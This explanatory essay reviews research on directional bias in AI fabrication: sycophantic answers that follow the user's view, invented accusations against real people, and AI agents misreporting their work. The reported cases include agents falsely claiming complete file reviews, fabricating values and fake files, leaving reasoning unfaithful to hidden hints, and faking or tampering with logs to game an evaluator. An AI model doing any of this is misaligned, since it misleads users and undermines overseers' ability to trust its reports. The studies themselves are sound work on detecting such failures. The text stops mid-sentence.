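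Whisper's invented text doesn't obviously lean toward dark content. Much of it is bland or polite, like what people say in online videos. This is roughly what the context view predicts for a system that has only learned to continue its training data. Politeness in a made-up sentence also doesn't have to come from raters, because thanking the audience is already common in recorded speech.

Whisper is weak evidence that preference training makes confabulations agreeable. It had no such training and can invent violence, as we would expect if the claim were true. But chatbots with preference training can do so too, as ChatGPT did when it told a Norwegian man that he had murdered his children. Whisper also differs from chatbots in its data, task and size, any of which could affect what it makes up. A fair comparison would have one language model fill the same gaps in the same documents before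 and after preference training.

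## Does fabricated content follow the person asking?

Whisper transcribes speech, whereas a chatbot answers questions, which often imply an opinion about what the answer should be. Researchers can test whether fabricated answers follow that opinion by using mirrored prompts, which ask for the same unknown fact twice, once with a favourable premise and once with an unfavourable one.

An admiring manager and a hostile one might each ask what the unreadable pages of the staff review say about the employee's teamwork. If the model invents an answer, a fixed positive lean will lead it to tell both managers that the teamwork was good, while sycophancy will lead it to tell the admiring manager that it was good and the hostile one that it was bad.

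A model can do some of each. If e₁ is the signed error for the admiring manager and e₂ the error for the hostile one, then

fixed lean = (e₁ + e₂)/2 and following = (e₁ − e₂)/2.

With errors of +3 and −1, the fixed lean is their average, +1, and the model follows the person asking by half their difference, 2. Someone who tested only the admiring manager would see +3 and think the fixed lean was three times as large as it is.

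Opposite signs don't prove that the model is trying to please anyone, because the context view predicts them too. The manager also knows the employee, so her opinion is some evidence, and a model with nothing else to go on could reasonably lean toward it when guessing. But her opinion wouldn't justify claiming that page two contains the same judgment.

### Leading a model toward praise or blame

*Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Shangguan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "fawning hallucination" for false content that a model generates to fit a view expressed in the prompt. The researchers tested six open models, from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-70B, on 2,000 film reviews and 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The models had to classify each review as positive or negative and explain why.

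The researchers then added a leading question that pointed to the wrong answer. The simpler kind was a remark such as "I'm pretty sure it's positive". For the other kind, GPT-4o took details from the review, changed any that conflicted with the wrong answer, and put them into a question beginning "Given that the text mentions". The film questions contained one such detail, and the Yelp questions contained three.

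On film reviews, Llama-2-13B's accuracy fell from 94% to 67% with the simple remark and to 39% with the altered detail. Since 39% is worse than guessing, the model adopted the wrong answer more often than not. The remark hardly affected Llama-3-70B, but the altered detail lowered its accuracy from 95% to 87%.

In one example, a golfer's review describes a favourite course that has fallen into disrepair. Asked neutrally, Llama-2-13B called the review negative. A leading question then mentioned a "helpful GPS feature" on the carts, although the golfer had complained that it kept disabling them. The model called the review positive and explained that the golfer was "generally pleased with the renovations". In another example, the model's answer about a fan's mildly critical review of a restaurant brunch changed from positive to negative when the question listed the faults.

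Shangguan and colleagues don't report the two directions separately, but their scores determine the split. Accuracy gives the total number of errors, E. If F1, their other score, treats "positive" as the target label, as is usual, it equals 2T/(2T + E), where T is the number of positive reviews labelled correctly. Solving for T gives these results for the film reviews:

| Model | Remark: positive called negative | Remark: negative called positive | Altered detail: positive called negative | Altered detail: negative called positive |
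|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 56% | 68% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 44% | 21% | 65% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 9% | 88% | 18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 22% | 11% | 53% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 6% | 5% | 20% | 6% |

Every model was easier to lead toward the negative label than the positive one. The same was true on Yelp for all but Llama-2-13B. A model with a strong positive lean should be easier to lead toward the positive label. The models may have tilted the other way because favourable reviews usually mention a fault or two that a model can cite, while a scathing review may contain no praise.

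These models are old and had to choose between two labels, with no option for "mixed". The evidence is mostly about how they judged a text they had in full, although their explanations sometimes included unsupported statements, as in the golf example.

### False premises in medicine

Medical experiments come closer to real fabrication. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests that assumed a difference between two names for the same drug, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Because both names refer to the same drug, a model must invent any advantage it describes. Earlier tests had established that the models could match the names.

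GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Swapping the brand and generic names gave similar results, so the models were not simply favouring one kind of name but supplying whichever difference the request assumed. This is good evidence that fabricated content follows the premise of a request, but little evidence about whether it leans positive or negative, because an answer that praises one name disparages the other.

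The behaviour was also easy to change, so the models evidently had the knowledge they needed and weren't using it. When the prompt allowed refusal and told the model to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Fine-tuning on 300 examples raised GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate from 12% to 100% on cancer drugs that were not in the fine-tuning data.

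A larger experiment did vary whether the questions were positive or negative. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models matched questions about 15 proven and 15 unproven cancer treatments. For example, the user might ask about a treatment "being effective" or "being ineffective", and later say that they would proceed with it or avoid it. Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded the 1,272 conversations, counting a conversation as unsafe if it scored poorly on a safety rubric or contained a serious failure, such as endorsing something harmful.

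| Treatment | Unsafe when the user favoured it | Unsafe when the user doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| Unproven | 15.4% | 1.6% |

The models failed users who wrongly doubted a treatment about as often as users who wrongly believed in one. This is what we would expect if fabricated content follows the user's view. If the models leaned positive whatever the user believed, they would mainly fail those who wrongly believed in a treatment.

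Across both kinds of treatment, favourable wording still led to unsafe conversations more often than unfavourable wording, 12.2% of the time compared with 7.5%. But the last question in each conversation asked for promotional content, and 105 of the 111 conversations with a serious failure involved such content. The difference may arise because an advertisement for a treatment is riskier than an article against one. The grader also matched the human classification in only 73% of a validation sample, so small differences deserve little weight.

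Giving a model the evidence seems to limit the effect. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" from the same clinical trial abstracts. Answers to opposite wordings reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positive wording. Opposite wording therefore added about four percentage points of disagreement to the roughly 24 points that occurred without it. Agreement rates can't show whether the answers moved toward the conclusion the wording suggested or away from it.

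Challenging a model after it has answered correctly is a harder test. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions. When the user's first message contained a false claim, models endorsed it in 2.5% of trials. When the user raised the claim after a correct answer, models abandoned that answer in 7.0% of trials. The rate after a challenge ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS-120B also judged the answers, including its own, which could have biased the results, but its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters.

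Models also gave in more often to supposed physicians (9.0% of challenges) than to laypeople (5.0%). Deferring to a physician is often sensible, so some of these concessions look more like misplaced trust than flattery.

Kouzy and colleagues found the reverse in their cancer study, with unsafe results in 5.2% of longer conversations, compared with 14.7% when each question was asked separately. The two findings don't really conflict. In the cancer study, a model that had already expressed doubts about a treatment could take them into account when the user asked for an advertisement. The other study counted only cases in which the model had already given a correct answer for the user to challenge.

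### Do newer models still do it?

Fabricated content does follow the person asking, although simple tests increasingly miss this. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates between 0% and 6.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano on several probes. According to the paper, some older tests find almost no sycophancy because they have become too easy.

The broadest check on current models is *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), which covers 106 models released over about four years. The models answered questions about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh tested both options in every decision, which cancels out any preference a model has for one of them.

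Older models tended to agree more when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally. Many newer ones agree less, by 32 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Compared with the neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less with the "right?" version and 48 points more with the "I've settled" version. Both versions reveal what the user wants, so its resistance seems to depend on how the question is worded.

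Nothing is at stake in agreeing about a cat's name, and the models could reply only yes or no, so factual questions are a better guide to errors. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy in answers about images and found overall rates of about 44% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 17% to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-Mini's rate was about 60% on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images.

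*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,600 factual questions, with right and wrong suggestions from the user. Every model was most accurate after a right suggestion and least accurate after a wrong one. Larger models were better at resisting wrong suggestions when they would otherwise have answered correctly, but no better at correcting answers they already had wrong. Scale may therefore help least where a model lacks the fact, which is also where fabrication begins.

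"We think the answer is X" lowered accuracy the most, by 29 points. A wrong answer attributed to an expert caused the next largest drop, 16 points. The standard "I think the answer is X" had less effect than either. If sycophancy were the only cause, the user's own opinion should lower accuracy more than a stranger's. Part of the drop must come from models treating any claim in the prompt as information, as the context view predicts.

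Following also comes in degrees. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, propose a score for mirrored prompts:

S = log₁₀[P(yes | user suggests yes) / P(yes | user suggests no)].

The full formula adds a tiny constant to each probability to avoid dividing by zero. A score of zero means the suggestion made no difference, and 0.3 means the model said yes about twice as often when the user suggested that answer. On disputes in which someone asked whether they had behaved badly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which correspond to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero on public debate questions, meaning it moved slightly away from the user's suggestion on average.

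The score measures only how much a model's answers follow the suggestion, not any fixed lean toward yes or no. A model that says yes 90% of the time after one suggestion and 45% after the other gets 0.3. So does a model that says yes 20% and 10% of the time, even though the first model usually says yes and the second usually says no. Researchers would need to report both probabilities to show which way a model leans.

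Models sometimes take a middle position instead of fully changing sides. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged opinions from a Reddit forum independently and when replying to the person who held them. Disagreement often became partial agreement. When the independent judgment was already mixed, the reply often either agreed fully or took no position. A user who is told only that "there are good points on both sides" may never learn that the model disagreed when it judged the opinion independently.

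### Flattering and damaging falsehoods about politicians

Unlike these experiments, *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, compared how readily models accept flattering and damaging falsehoods about a person. It assigned GPT-4o and DeepSeek an attitude toward a world leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable. The models then rated their agreement with false or misleading statements that glorified or attacked each of six leaders. The statements included a flattering claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears and a damaging claim that Xi Jinping was under house arrest during a coup.

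A more favourable assigned attitude strongly increased both models' agreement with the flattering statements. A hostile attitude only weakly increased GPT-4o's agreement with the attacks, which was also much lower overall. It strongly increased DeepSeek's agreement with most attacks, but had almost no effect for those on Xi and Emmanuel Macron. Chang and colleagues call this misinformation valence bias and attribute it to guardrails, the restrictions that developers place on what a model will say.

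This suggests that models follow the person asking more readily toward praise than toward criticism, the opposite of what the film reviews suggest. The subject may explain the difference. Calling a positive film review negative harms nobody, while developers have good reason to stop a model from accusing a politician of a crime.

However, each leader had only one statement of each kind, and the pairs don't match. Bear-riding is silly, while the attack on Putin was that he had ordered the destruction of COVID-19 vaccine stockpiles. The attack on Macron was a claim about his wife's gender. A model might reject one statement more firmly because it is less plausible or more offensive, regardless of whether it is positive or negative. The researchers also supplied all the statements, so the results concern what models will endorse. A guardrail that blocks a well-known smear might not block a new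 one that the model makes up.

### Invented accusations

Models do invent new accusations, which are the strongest evidence against the idea that confabulations always lean toward the pleasant. When asked who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was, ChatGPT falsely accused the Norwegian man of murder. Other cases have reached the courts, and each is worth checking for a leading question or word association that could explain the accusation.

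James Keene is an author and television producer whose story Apple TV dramatized in *Black Bird*. He is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the complaint alleges that in May 2025 an overview stated that Keene was serving life without parole and cited Wikipedia, whose article did not contain that claim. A later overview allegedly stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. When asked about Keene's net worth, Google allegedly answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth".

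Association explains this error better than sycophancy does, because a question about someone's money doesn't invite an accusation. *Black Bird* is about Keene's attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison, and a life sentence fits the suspect, not Keene. The system may have attached the suspect's facts to Keene, who appears in the same articles. Ravichander and colleagues found that most unsupported statements in news summaries were scrambled versions of something in the source, and this would be the same kind of error.

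None of Keene's allegations has been proven. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, alleging that the false statements had continued. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by October 15.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Meta and Google. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes his 2025 complaint against Meta, which alleged that its Llama model generated false claims that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol and been arrested. Articles about conservative activists often mention the riot, so an association is plausible here too. But a hostile user could also have asked a leading question, and only the exact prompt could rule that out. Meta settled in August 2025. The suit against Google continues after the company failed to have it dismissed in July 2026,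 according to *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026).

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a German court found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google said on June 12 it would appeal. The court's finding establishes that the claims were false, but not why the system made them.

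Two older examples recounted in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* have clearer explanations. In one, ChatGPT said a mayor had gone to prison for bribery, when he had been the whistleblower. His name and the word "bribery" presumably appeared together often, and the model reversed his role. In the other, a user asked for examples of sexual harassment by law professors, with newspaper quotations. ChatGPT claimed that a professor had tried to touch a student and cited an article that doesn't exist. The request presupposed wrongdoing, so the invention matched it, much as the drug models invented the differences they were asked to explain.

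A leading question could explain one of the accusations, and word association could explain at least two. Neither explains Holmen's case very well, though the style of crime reporting could. None of the cases requires a general lean toward the negative to explain it.

### Why lawsuits can't give a rate

People don't sue over invented praise. If a chatbot falsely credits someone with a medal, they may correct the error or enjoy it, but they have no claim for defamation.

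Suppose one model makes 10,000 false statements about real people, 9,000 flattering and 1,000 damaging, and a second model makes 1,000 flattering and 9,000 damaging ones. If one in a hundred damaging statements leads to a lawsuit, the first model will cause 10 suits and the second 90. Every suit will be about a damaging statement, so the content of the suits doesn't show whether a model mostly flatters people or mostly defames them.

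The number of lawsuits could distinguish them only if researchers knew how many false statements each model had made and how often people sue, and they know neither. Many people never see what a chatbot says about them, and a television producer can hire a lawyer more easily than most. The same taxonomy lists "ethical violations" as 6% of hallucinations in some analyses, but that category also includes harmful and legally incorrect content, so it can't supply the missing count of false statements.

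The cases are therefore compatible with a strong average lean in either direction. Measuring the average would require asking neutral questions about a random sample of people and having raters score every false statement in the answers, including the flattering ones.

### The experiment that is missing

Tests with mirrored prompts, in which users state opposite views, give good evidence that models follow the user. The user's stated view changes the labels, choices and medical advice that models produce, and can push them in either direction. A fixed positive lean strong enough to override the user would not produce these results. A weaker lean could still exist, but most of the studies could not detect it because they report accuracy or agreement, not whether the answers leaned positive or negative.

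Nobody seems to have run the test on unknown facts and rated only what the model invents. The drug-name experiment comes closest, but its inventions mix praise and blame in the same sentence. For the staff review, researchers could blank out two pages whose contents they know and send the rest with an admiring, a hostile or a neutral request. They would score the inventions and record how often the model's output mentions that the pages are blank, since a model that does this for only one kind of manager is also biased.

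Another version could attribute the hostile opinion to someone else: "Her last manager called her a nightmare, but I've always found her excellent." A model that follows the user should invent praise, while one that follows the most vivid claim in the prompt might invent faults. Preference training may strengthen the effect. In Parikh's tests of one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the increase in agreement from a stated choice grew from 19 to 42 points during DPO. It is still unknown whether invented facts shift as much as yes-or-no answers.

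## Do AI agents misreport their own work in their favour?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file reader or a web browser. The software around it logs every file it opens and every command it runs. When the agent finishes, it writes a report for the user. Researchers can check each claim in the report against the log, so this evidence concerns individual false statements, not whole texts. They mostly don't have to hide known facts from the model, as they do when testing what it makes up about facts it doesn't know.

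If an agent is asked to read 100 staff reviews, opens only 60 and reports that it has read them all, the report is a false success. The opposite error, a false failure, would be to read all 100 and report that 40 were left. Agents could make either error, so researchers need to count both to tell whether agents tend to misreport in their own favour.

### What random error would look like

If 60 of 100 tasks succeed and an unbiased agent misreports one outcome in ten at random, it will report 6 successes as failures and 4 failures as successes. In this case, only a ratio of false successes to false failures well above 4 to 6 would show a lean toward success.

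If an agent's reporting errors are random, the expected ratio of false successes to false failures depends on how hard the tasks are. When a share p of the tasks succeeds, there should be (1 − p)/p false successes for every false failure. For example, if 10 of 100 tasks succeed, a 10% error rate should give 9 false successes and 1 false failure without any bias. Researchers often choose hard tasks, so even a large number of false successes can be weak evidence of bias. It is better to compare the share of failures that the agent reports as successes with the share of successes that it reports as failures.

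Retrying can skew an agent's reports towards success even when its checks are equally likely to err in either direction. An agent that wrongly concludes it has failed will usually try again, so the mistake doesn't reach the final report. An agent that wrongly concludes it has succeeded stops and reports success. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of working, the agent's check misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, and it gets up to three attempts, starting afresh each time. In 100 tasks, it would report about 6 false successes and 1 false failure.

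### Claims to have read every file

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave long but possible jobs to twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One job was to vet 240 files of mathematical proofs, and another was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to hide anything. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool output.

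Even by this lenient test, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80% of the 774 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Only the explicit claims are confabulations, though, and they can be a small share of the misleading reports. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review 8 times but left the gap unmentioned 54 times.

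The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had touched every file missed 32%.

However, the researchers did not count false failures. They put every run that touched all the files into a single category, whatever the agent reported. They also designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't carry over to everyday requests.

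In a further experiment, some agents had to split the work with subagents, which are copies or helpers that each take a part. The share of incomplete reviews that came with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the share of all runs with a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%.

Some errors concerned the contents of the files. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof, it often restated the flawed step in its correct form and certified the proof. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the flawed step alone had none. This resembles the silent inversions that Zahraei and colleagues found in summaries. Such errors make the document look better than it is, but the model may be recalling the standard argument rather than favouring good news.

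### Reports from real programming work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from a public collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). Because the agents were doing ordinary jobs, this figure is more informative about daily use than a rate from a specially designed test.

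In a different sample of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 235 (69%) overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent edited a program to repair its missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The edit did not have that effect, because every database instruction began with a comment and the agent's routine discarded them all for that reason.

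Yang and colleagues had no category for agents understating their success. Their method of finding cases would also tend to miss this, because a user who discovers that a supposedly broken program works has little reason to complain. Some of the other errors had no obvious direction, such as one agent's report that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The 69% describes errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so the share among all false claims could be different.

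### An audit that checked admissions too

In *AgentSWE* (2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then checked 61 final reports against the coding agents' actions, files and test feedback. These records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the nine contradicted reports had been distributed at random among the 61, the chance that all nine would be claims of completion is less than 2%.

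Even so, this is weaker evidence of a lean than it seems, because the tasks were very hard. On the task of building a new agent, the best model averaged 19 out of 100 when the researchers tested its work on new cases. Nearly every agent's work had real shortcomings, so an admission of one was likely to be true.

One of the contradicted reports also shows that an error can understate the agent's results and still favour the agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, but one of them had scored 36 and later 22. The false zeros hid the fact that the agent's changes had lowered that task's score.

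### When successes and failures are both on record

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer service and AppWorld, a set of personal tasks such as shopping and payments. In customer service, Advani checked only the 1,730 conversations in which the task had failed. The agent acknowledged a problem in 753 of them, more than the 616 in which it claimed success, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani didn't count how many of the 8,146 successful conversations ended with a false report of failure.

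AppWorld offers a better comparison because agents can finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. The paper's tables list 454 reports of "fail" from two kinds of agent and the same number of honest failures, so apparently none of these agents reported failure after succeeding.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) recorded both outcomes for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent had an explicit way to declare failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. The table compares these results with what equal error rates would produce. For the file reviews, a "failure" means an incomplete review.

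| Tasks | Failures reported as successes | Successes reported as failures | Expected if both rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 409 of 774 | Not counted | 193 of 366 |
| Customer service (Advani) | 616 of 1,730 | Not counted | 2,900 of 8,146 |
| AppWorld (Advani) | 1,425 of 1,879 | Apparently 0 of 589 | 447 of 589 |
| Desktop tasks (Kumar and colleagues) | 64 of 71 | 0 of 290 | 261 of 290 |

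The two complete comparisons are far from balanced, and retrying probably doesn't explain all of the imbalance. About 7% of the agent's claims of success were false in the earlier example, compared with about 71% in AppWorld. The check would have to be very poor to let so many failures through.

Another innocent explanation is that the agents guess the most common outcome. This could apply to the desktop agent, which fully solved 80% of its tasks. But it doesn't fit AppWorld. In the tasks for which agents reported an outcome there, they claimed success in 82% but succeeded in only about 24%. Agents guessing the most common outcome on AppWorld would have reported failure, though they may have been guessing based on what is common elsewhere. The AppWorld models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old.

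The middle view predicted that agents would report both failures and full successes as "mostly done". Unqualified claims of success don't fit that prediction. A full test would also need to check whether agents understate work that went perfectly, which these counts of success and failure don't measure.

### Forecasts and sabotaged tasks

Some researchers ask agents to estimate their own performance as a number, which makes it easy to calculate whether they overestimate and by how much. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares the scores agents predicted for themselves with their actual scores, and finds that the predictions were too high on average. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. The estimates were most accurate when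 the researchers presented the assessment as a search for bugs. This fits the context view, which predicts that the wording of a request will affect the report.

Other experiments deliberately interfere with the agents' work. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks in which actions could fail and objects could move. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and missed setbacks. *StressWeb* (2026) altered web pages while agents were using them. At worst, the agents claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

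But sabotage can by itself make errors lean in the agent's favour. The researchers made tasks go wrong and never secretly finished one for the agent, so an agent that simply assumed its actions had worked would err only by claiming false successes. Random error can also produce a high ratio of claimed to actual successes if actual successes are rare enough. If 2 tasks in 100 succeed and 9% of reports are wrong at random, the agent will claim about 5.3 times as many successes as it achieved.

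In one trial in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return a purchase, and the researchers' software sent back a forged confirmation. The agent declared the job finished without checking the order. Perhaps it should have checked, but the mistake was understandable because its false report matched the evidence it had received. The file reviews can't be excused this way, because there the agent's claim conflicted with what was already in its own log.

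### Missing files and broken tools

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested whether agents disclose problems that prevent them from completing a task as requested. In each of 200 tasks, they disabled the tool that reads files, supplied a file without the needed information, or asked for a document that did not exist. On average, the 11 models failed to disclose the problem in 62.5% of the tasks with the disabled tool and 76% of those with a file that lacked the needed information.

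When a document they needed did not exist online, agents created a fake file and used it without disclosing that it was fake in 45% of cases. In other trials, an agent's log showed "Dose found: None", yet the agent gave the user a specific, made-up dose. This error favours the agent because it implies that the search worked, although the dose itself is neither cheerful nor moderate.

Every task in this experiment had a real obstacle to report, so the experiment couldn't detect false reports of failure. Even a model that reported at random would have erred only towards success. The results do show that fabrication is common in these conditions and that requiring a fixed answer format makes it more likely. Such a format can leave little room for an honest answer, as when a form offers four options and no space to say that a file couldn't be opened. For the three models that Guo and colleagues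 tested further, removing the requirement reduced undisclosed failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points.

Two later papers help separate the effect of the failure from that of the instructions. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases after a tool failed. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply flagged the failure. When the instructions included an added sentence that named a failure state, dishonest reports fell by about 90%.

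*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) seems to conflict with this, because six models reported false success in 22.8% of responses even when the failure was explicitly visible. But in the first three models tested, the rate depended on the prompt. It was 85% when the prompt forced a choice and close to zero when the prompt was neutral. Prompts that encouraged the agent to conceal the failure also produced many unsupported reports. So agents usually report a failure honestly when it is visible and the request is neutral, but they can fabricate when the failure is unclear or the prompt doesn't allow an honest report.

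Agents can also fail to report an obstacle without inventing anything. In another test by Guo and colleagues, the agent could not read the requested file, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder. On average, the models answered using the substitute without mentioning the problem in 54% of cases.

### How models explain their answers

Models also explain why they chose an answer, often in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. Researchers can't simply check these explanations against a log of actions, because a log doesn't directly show a model's reasons. Instead, they change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions that influence.

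In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward wrong answers, for example by making (A) the correct option in every worked example or by adding the user's guess to the prompt. The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

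In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. They then examined the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models are no longer current, so the percentages may not apply to today's systems.

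When a model doesn't mention a hint it used, its answer looks better reasoned than it was. But these experiments cover only cases in which the hint had an effect, so they can't show how often a model credits a hint that made no difference. Studies that count only false successes have the same gap.

Another reason to keep these results separate from overclaiming is that the evidence against an overclaim is already in the agent's context, as Smyth and colleagues point out. A model that reports reading 100 files has a record of the 60 it opened. But a model explaining its answer may have no comparable record of what moved it toward option (A), so its explanation could be a guess.

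An agent's reasoning sometimes includes problems that its final report leaves out. The desktop agent in the study by Kumar and colleagues wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", then declared the task done. In another failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, but reported it as done. Of its 64 false claims of success, 61 mentioned no obstacle. In the customer service tests, by contrast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued in its reasoning that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. It also had the highest rate of false success, at 79% of its failures.

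### Reward, imitation or concealment

One explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final report, a false but convincing claim of success can score as well as finished work and better than an honest admission of failure. The incentive is strongest where the grader can't check, as the pleasing view predicts. Smyth and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, though they did not test whether such rewards cause overclaiming. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

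The same result could occur even with a careful grader. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always completes them, a model that learns to report that the work is done earns the same reward as one that learns to do the work and then report it. The two would behave differently only later, when a user asks for something tedious that the model might not finish.

OpenAI's attempt to correct o3 suggests that rewards matter but that a narrow correction may have only a limited effect. The company trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. GPT-5, which also had training against deception, disclosed the problem every time the document it needed did not exist online, but it failed to disclose 62.5% of the unreadable files in the same study. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete file reviews.

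Imitation of human writing could produce much of the same behaviour without a reward. People often announce finished work, in release notes or confirmations to customers, but may write nothing when they abandon a task. A model trained on that record would learn that work reports usually announce success. The AppWorld results are compatible with this explanation, because those older models probably had much less training on long agent tasks than current ones. But they had also been through preference training, so the results can't separate the two causes. The software around a model can also bias its reports. In two other AppWorld set-ups, agents wrote "success" all 2,602 times they reported an outcome, which may reflect how the software ended a task as much as anything the model had learned.

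Imitation is a weaker explanation for how easily the reports change. The desktop agent never declared failure at the end of a task, but when the same model ran a separate check before the agent started, it rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. The model could evidently recognize and report an obstacle when that was its task. A general habit of announcing success could produce both results only if it depended heavily on the setting. Reward could explain the difference if training mostly graded finished tasks, but nobody has tested that on this model.

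The remaining explanation is that agents deliberately conceal failure. Guo and colleagues call it deception when an agent gives a confident number after the log shows "None", but their definition covers any report that looks more successful than the log, regardless of intent. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception by the desktop agent. The tenfold drop after one added sentence also suggests unclear instructions more than a settled aim to deceive, although an agent with such an aim might comply when it expects someone to check.

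In other settings, agents have concealed their actions in seemingly deliberate ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR, whose findings Smyth and colleagues cite, found that agents that expected a scorer to inspect their logs had tested ways to tamper with those logs. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Those agents were trying to game an evaluation, and faking a log takes more than writing "all files reviewed" at the end of a long job. For ordinary work reports, the better-supported explanation is that agents are rewarded for apparent success. Imitation and unclear failure messages probably contribute too.

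## What directional errors mean for human oversight

Someone who supervises many AI agents can't read every log, so they mostly judge the work by the agents' own reports. How much they gain from reading more reports depends on whether the errors in them tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose each report rates a piece of work, and its error has an average b (the bias) and a random spread σ around that average. If the random parts are independent, averaging n reports divides their variance by n but leaves the bias untouched, so

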